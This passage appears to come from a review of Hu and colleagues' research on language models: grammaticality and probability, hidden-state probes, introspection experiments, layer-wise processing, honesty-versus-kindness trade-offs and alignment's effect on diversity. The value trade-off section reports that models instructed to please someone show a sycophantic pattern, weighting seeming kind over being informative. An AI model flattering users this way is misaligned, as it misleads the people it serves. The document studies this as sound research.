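Within each row, the correct sentence is much more probable than the faulty one. But the faulty version of the common message is a thousand times more probable than the correct version of the rare one, so no single probability cut-off can separate the correct sentences from the faulty ones.

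The account makes three predictions. First, across many minimal pairs, the probabilities of the correct and faulty sentences should rise and fall together, because both depend on the message. Second, pairs with a bigger difference in probability should also have a bigger difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. Third, probability may do a poor job of separating correct sentences from faulty ones when their messages are unrelated.

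Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened when the sentences were less similar in meaning. Differences in probability also matched differences in human ratings. This match was weaker for less similar pairs in English, but the Chinese data, with only 213 pairs, showed no clear pattern. The team suggested several possible reasons, including the quality of the Chinese models.

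To test the third prediction, they used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence gets a higher value than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency, although they got about 80% of the minimal pairs right.

This is a good answer to Leivada and colleagues, because overlapping probabilities are no longer evidence that a model lacks knowledge of grammar. But a model that knew no grammar would also separate the sentences badly, so positive evidence still has to come from minimal pairs. The account also leaves a puzzle, which its authors acknowledge, about why models almost always write grammatical text when their probabilities separate good and bad sentences so poorly.

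### Looking inside the models

Two papers from 2026 looked for grammar in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues, including Levy, took 50,000 sentences from newswire and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the intact sentences from the damaged ones using only the hidden states.

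The probe did better than string probability on English grammar tests compiled by linguists, whether or not the sentences were paired. It did worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical. It therefore measured something closer to grammar than to likelihood, and its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (0.09 to 0.47). A probe trained on English also generally did better than probability in six other languages, though not on Dutch minimal pairs.

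Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. (Jane Li works in Hu's department at Johns Hopkins.) They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and classified new sentences by where they fell along the line between the two averages. The probe worked on some of the 67 test sets in every model, from 13% of them in the smallest to 94% in the largest. When they built it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

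Li and Kim's grammar probe succeeded in 56% of tests on grammar and about 11% of tests on other properties, such as plausibility or truth. They conclude that the probe detects mostly grammar, but partly a more general sense of what makes a sentence acceptable.

These results support Hu and colleagues against the critics, because a model can represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences even when the probabilities it assigns to them overlap. However, a probe may find information that a model never uses when it writes, so the results do not establish that this representation keeps the model's own text grammatical.

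Probing results complicate Hu and Levy's suggestion that competence lies in string probabilities, since some of a model's grammatical knowledge is easier to detect in its hidden states. Which method reveals more depends on the model. Li and Kim found that, on minimal pairs, probability beat a probe of the hidden states by up to 13 percentage points in small models, while the probe led by up to 7 in some larger ones.

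## Work at Harvard and Johns Hopkins on self-report, processing and values

When Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct measurement in 2023, the models they tested often gave wrong answers to questions about grammar. By 2025 large models usually got such questions right, but it was unclear whether their answers drew on the same probabilities that guide their writing or whether they had learned to answer such questions separately. If a model's answers draw on those probabilities, it can introspect, or report on its own internal states, and researchers could learn about it by asking it.

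### Two scores and a near-identical twin

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested for introspection in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model two scores on every minimal pair. The direct score is the log probability of one sentence in the pair minus that of the other.

To get the prompted score, the team asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", which it answered with "1" or "2". They asked it with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, so that a bias toward answering "1" would cancel out.

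Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2 when the correct sentence comes first. When it comes second, the model gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4. The differences in natural logarithms are 1.39 and 0.41, so the prompted score is their average, 0.90 in favour of the correct sentence.

If a model introspects, its prompted scores should follow its direct scores across many pairs, but they could also do so without introspection. Models that learned English from similar text assign high probability to many of the same sentences, so one model's answers partly predict another's probabilities. A model's answers may fit its own probabilities best only because no other model is as similar to it.

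The right comparison is therefore with a near-identical model. Some of the OLMo-2 models differ only in the random numbers they started training with. If a model draws on its own probabilities, its answers should fit those probabilities better than they fit a near-identical model's. The team also measured how similar the direct scores were for each pair of models, and checked whether models predicted themselves better than expected from that similarity.

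Every model beat chance on grammar both when prompted and when scored directly, but the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The correlation between prompted and direct scores never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on word prediction, had the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer for both methods to find.

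The study also qualifies Hu and Levy's earlier result. On grammar, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured directly, but models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when prompted. In word prediction, the large models were nearly perfect either way. A large model's accurate answers need not come from its own probabilities, since it may have learned from text what English speakers consider correct. Song and colleagues conclude that what models can report about language is real knowledge, but distinct from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities.

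The twins may be too strict a control. Their direct scores matched so closely that the team could not statistically distinguish the match from a perfect one, which left little room for a self-advantage to appear. Only the OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had twins. For the largest models, the most similar models were versions with different further training. The negative result is therefore strongest for fairly small models, and the team accepts that larger, closed models might do better.

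### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier found evidence of introspection. They trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new sets of prompts, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it.

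Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, any of which could give Llama an advantage in predicting Llama. They also point out that the models needed training to show strong signs of introspection. Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, but the models still struggled with questions about longer outputs, such as stories.

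The objection about similarity is weaker against another of Binder and colleagues' experiments. They changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no facts about the new behaviour, and the model still predicted its own behaviour accurately. Differences between Llama and GPT-4o can't explain that result. The two studies are compatible if training can teach a model to use information about itself that it would not otherwise report.

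### What should count as introspection

Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the description. Their example was a model that wrote a sentence and then used it to judge whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low.

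Song, Lederman and colleagues, again including Hu and Mahowald, found this too generous in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). They imagine someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on them while they slept, and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation or less.

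To test the temperature example, they had two GPT and two Gemini models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and their accuracy was no higher than chance in either case.

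This refutes the example but is weak evidence about introspection in general, because the network has no direct access to the temperature setting. Software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities.

### Injected thoughts

Better evidence for introspection comes from experiments that change a model's hidden states and then ask the model about them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with models made by Anthropic, where Lindsey works. Lindsey recorded a model's hidden states for text in capital letters, subtracted those for a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's hidden states while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before writing anything on that theme, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.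 With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

Two of Hu's co-authors, Lederman and Mahowald, repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of usable replies, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 32%. Neither model reported one in any of 80 control runs. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time and Llama at most 13%, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it.

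Even the detection rates should be discounted somewhat, because an injection can also produce false claims of other kinds. Under one of the stronger injections, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. At the layers where the effect was most robust, however, Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims.

The newer results do not overturn the finding about grammar, because noticing a disturbance is different from reporting which of two sentences one finds more probable. They do count against any general claim that untrained models cannot introspect. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) bases its criterion for privileged access on the definition that Hu helped to write. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still describes privileged access in language models as a matter of debate.

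### Chicago, then Springfield

Hu has also studied whether models reach their answers in a similar way to people. In the Kempner Institute profile, Hu gives the example of naming the capital of Illinois. Many people first think of Chicago, the state's biggest city, and have to suppress that answer before they can say Springfield.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers usually read its probabilities only after the last one. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) applied the final step that produces these probabilities to every layer, to see which answer was most probable at each one. They tested 18 language models, from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image models.

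In a model with five layers, the log odds of Springfield against Chicago after each layer might be −0.5, −2, −1, 0.8 and 1.5. A negative number means that Chicago, the wrong answer, is ahead. The team's "change of mind" measure is the largest lead of the wrong answer that the model later overturns, here 2. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, here the fourth.

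They compared capital-city questions for 42 places where the wrong option was the largest city with questions for 20 where it was a less tempting city, such as Marseilles for France. Other questions involved atypical animals (is a whale a mammal or a fish?), jobs with gender stereotypes, and logical arguments whose validity clashed with common beliefs. Models generally settled on the right answer later when the wrong one was tempting. They also showed larger shifts between answers, except on the stereotypes and the arguments. On the capitals, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B tended to switch from the tempting city to the right one. The small GPT-2 preferred the tempting city throughout, while the largest model always preferred the right one.

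The researchers logged every keystroke as 56 people typed the capitals, and had 41 others choose between two cities. They also used data from earlier studies, including the mouse movements of 108 people sorting animals. They tested whether the layer-by-layer measures could predict people's accuracy, response times and corrections better than the final probabilities alone. Many of them could, and the result extended to recognising distorted images. But many combinations of model, measure and behaviour showed almost no relationship. Larger models predicted people's behaviour better for the logical arguments and the choice between two cities, but worse for the animals.

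People answered only the 42 tempting questions about capitals, so that part of the study can show that some tempting questions are harder than others for both people and models, but not that temptation itself slows both down. Hu and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive". Hu told the Kempner Institute that if the link holds up, models could predict which new tasks people will find hard.

### Snow, fire and yesterday

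In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent the differences between common, less common, impossible and nonsensical events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They took pairs of sentences from different categories, averaged the differences between their hidden states, and used the result to sort new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method worked at least as well as using sentence probability.

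The hidden states also predicted people's judgments of what is possible. These are some results for one model, Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to ... | People answering "possible" | Predicted from hidden states | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

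As with grammar, a sentence's probability combines many factors that a model's hidden states partly separate. The finest distinction, between the improbable and the impossible, emerged last in training, and young children also have trouble with it.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

A friend asks what you thought of a cake that deserves one star out of five. You could be honest or kind, and you may also care about seeming honest or kind. Psychologists had already built a mathematical model of how people balance these goals. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, a team that included Hu, applied it to language models. It gives each possible remark a total value:

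total value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

A remark rates high on information if the listener can work out the true rating from it, and high on kindness if it suggests a good rating. It rates high on impression if it leads the listener to believe that the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The higher a remark's total value, the more likely the speaker is to choose it.

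In an invented example that ignores impression, "terrible" scores 0 for information and 1 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores −1 and 2. A speaker who gives information a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3 values the remarks at 0.3 and −0.1, and so prefers "terrible". With the weights swapped, the values are 0.7 and 1.1, and the speaker prefers "not amazing". The researchers recorded which of eight remarks a language model chose in many such situations, then estimated the weights that would best explain its choices.

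They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a little, or a moderate amount before the answer. One estimate was the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). It was 0.23 higher with a little reasoning than with none, and 0.21 higher with a moderate amount. For Google and OpenAI, the versions with and without reasoning were different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the increase.

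Instructions had a larger effect on the models than on people. When the researchers told the models to make someone feel good, the estimates matched a pattern the team had proposed for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, with a lot of weight on seeming kind and little on being informative or actually kind. This is a plausible description of flattery, but the team has not yet tested it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

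The team also followed two open models, each through four versions of the training that adapts a model to people's preferences. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or training method, so a developer who wants a different balance may have to start with a different base model.

### Do aligned models think alike?

Some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments. That would work only if simulated people differed from one another as real people do. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether they do, using ten open models with 7 billion parameters each. The models formed five pairs. In four pairs, only one model had been aligned, meaning trained on human or AI preferences. In the fifth, both had been aligned,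 but one had received less of this training.

In the first task, each simulated person named the colour that goes best with each of 199 words, and did so twice. The team scored the answers by comparing differences between people with differences within each person. This distinguishes a group in which one person links "fame" with gold both times and another links it with red both times from a group in which everyone wavers between the two colours. The answers vary just as much overall in both groups, but everyone in the second shares the same association. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came close. Aligned models scored about 0.5 lower on average than their partners, a small difference compared with the gap between models and people.

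The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The team used the answers to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one concept of a word. For people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models were well below the human level, although a few without alignment reached it. Alignment lowered the estimate by about 0.08, and the models generally did not reproduce people's greater disagreement about politicians than about animals.

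Telling a model to answer as a particular person, with a given age, job and home town, did not solve the problem of low diversity. Putting irrelevant or scrambled text before the question increased diversity more. The models were small and are now old, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

### Public views on AI safety

Song, Hu and colleagues write that introspection would be a powerful tool for checking whether a model is safe and aligned with human goals. Without it, people can trust a model's reports about itself only to a limited extent. In the earlier paper on grammar, Hu and two co-authors called for more carefully controlled work before anyone attributes self-awareness or "moral status" to models.

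In the diversity study, Murthy, Ullman and Hu suggest that aligning models' values to make them safer may make them less safe in another sense, by narrowing the range of thought and opinion they represent. They want researchers to understand this trade-off before using models in place of people.

In the 2024 tutorial with Hermann and colleagues, Hu distinguished two reasons for testing a model. A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned should remove every unrelated difficulty from the test. Someone who needs a model to behave a certain way under all conditions should look for conditions in which it fails. Much of Hu's own work is the first kind of testing, where a good result does not guarantee that a model will behave well in use.

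In the encyclopedia article, Hu connects evaluation to regulation, governance and personhood, and notes that companies often test models on private data without disclosing how they designed the tests. Hu takes no position on catastrophic risk or particular AI laws in any of these papers, the tutorial or the Kempner Institute profile.
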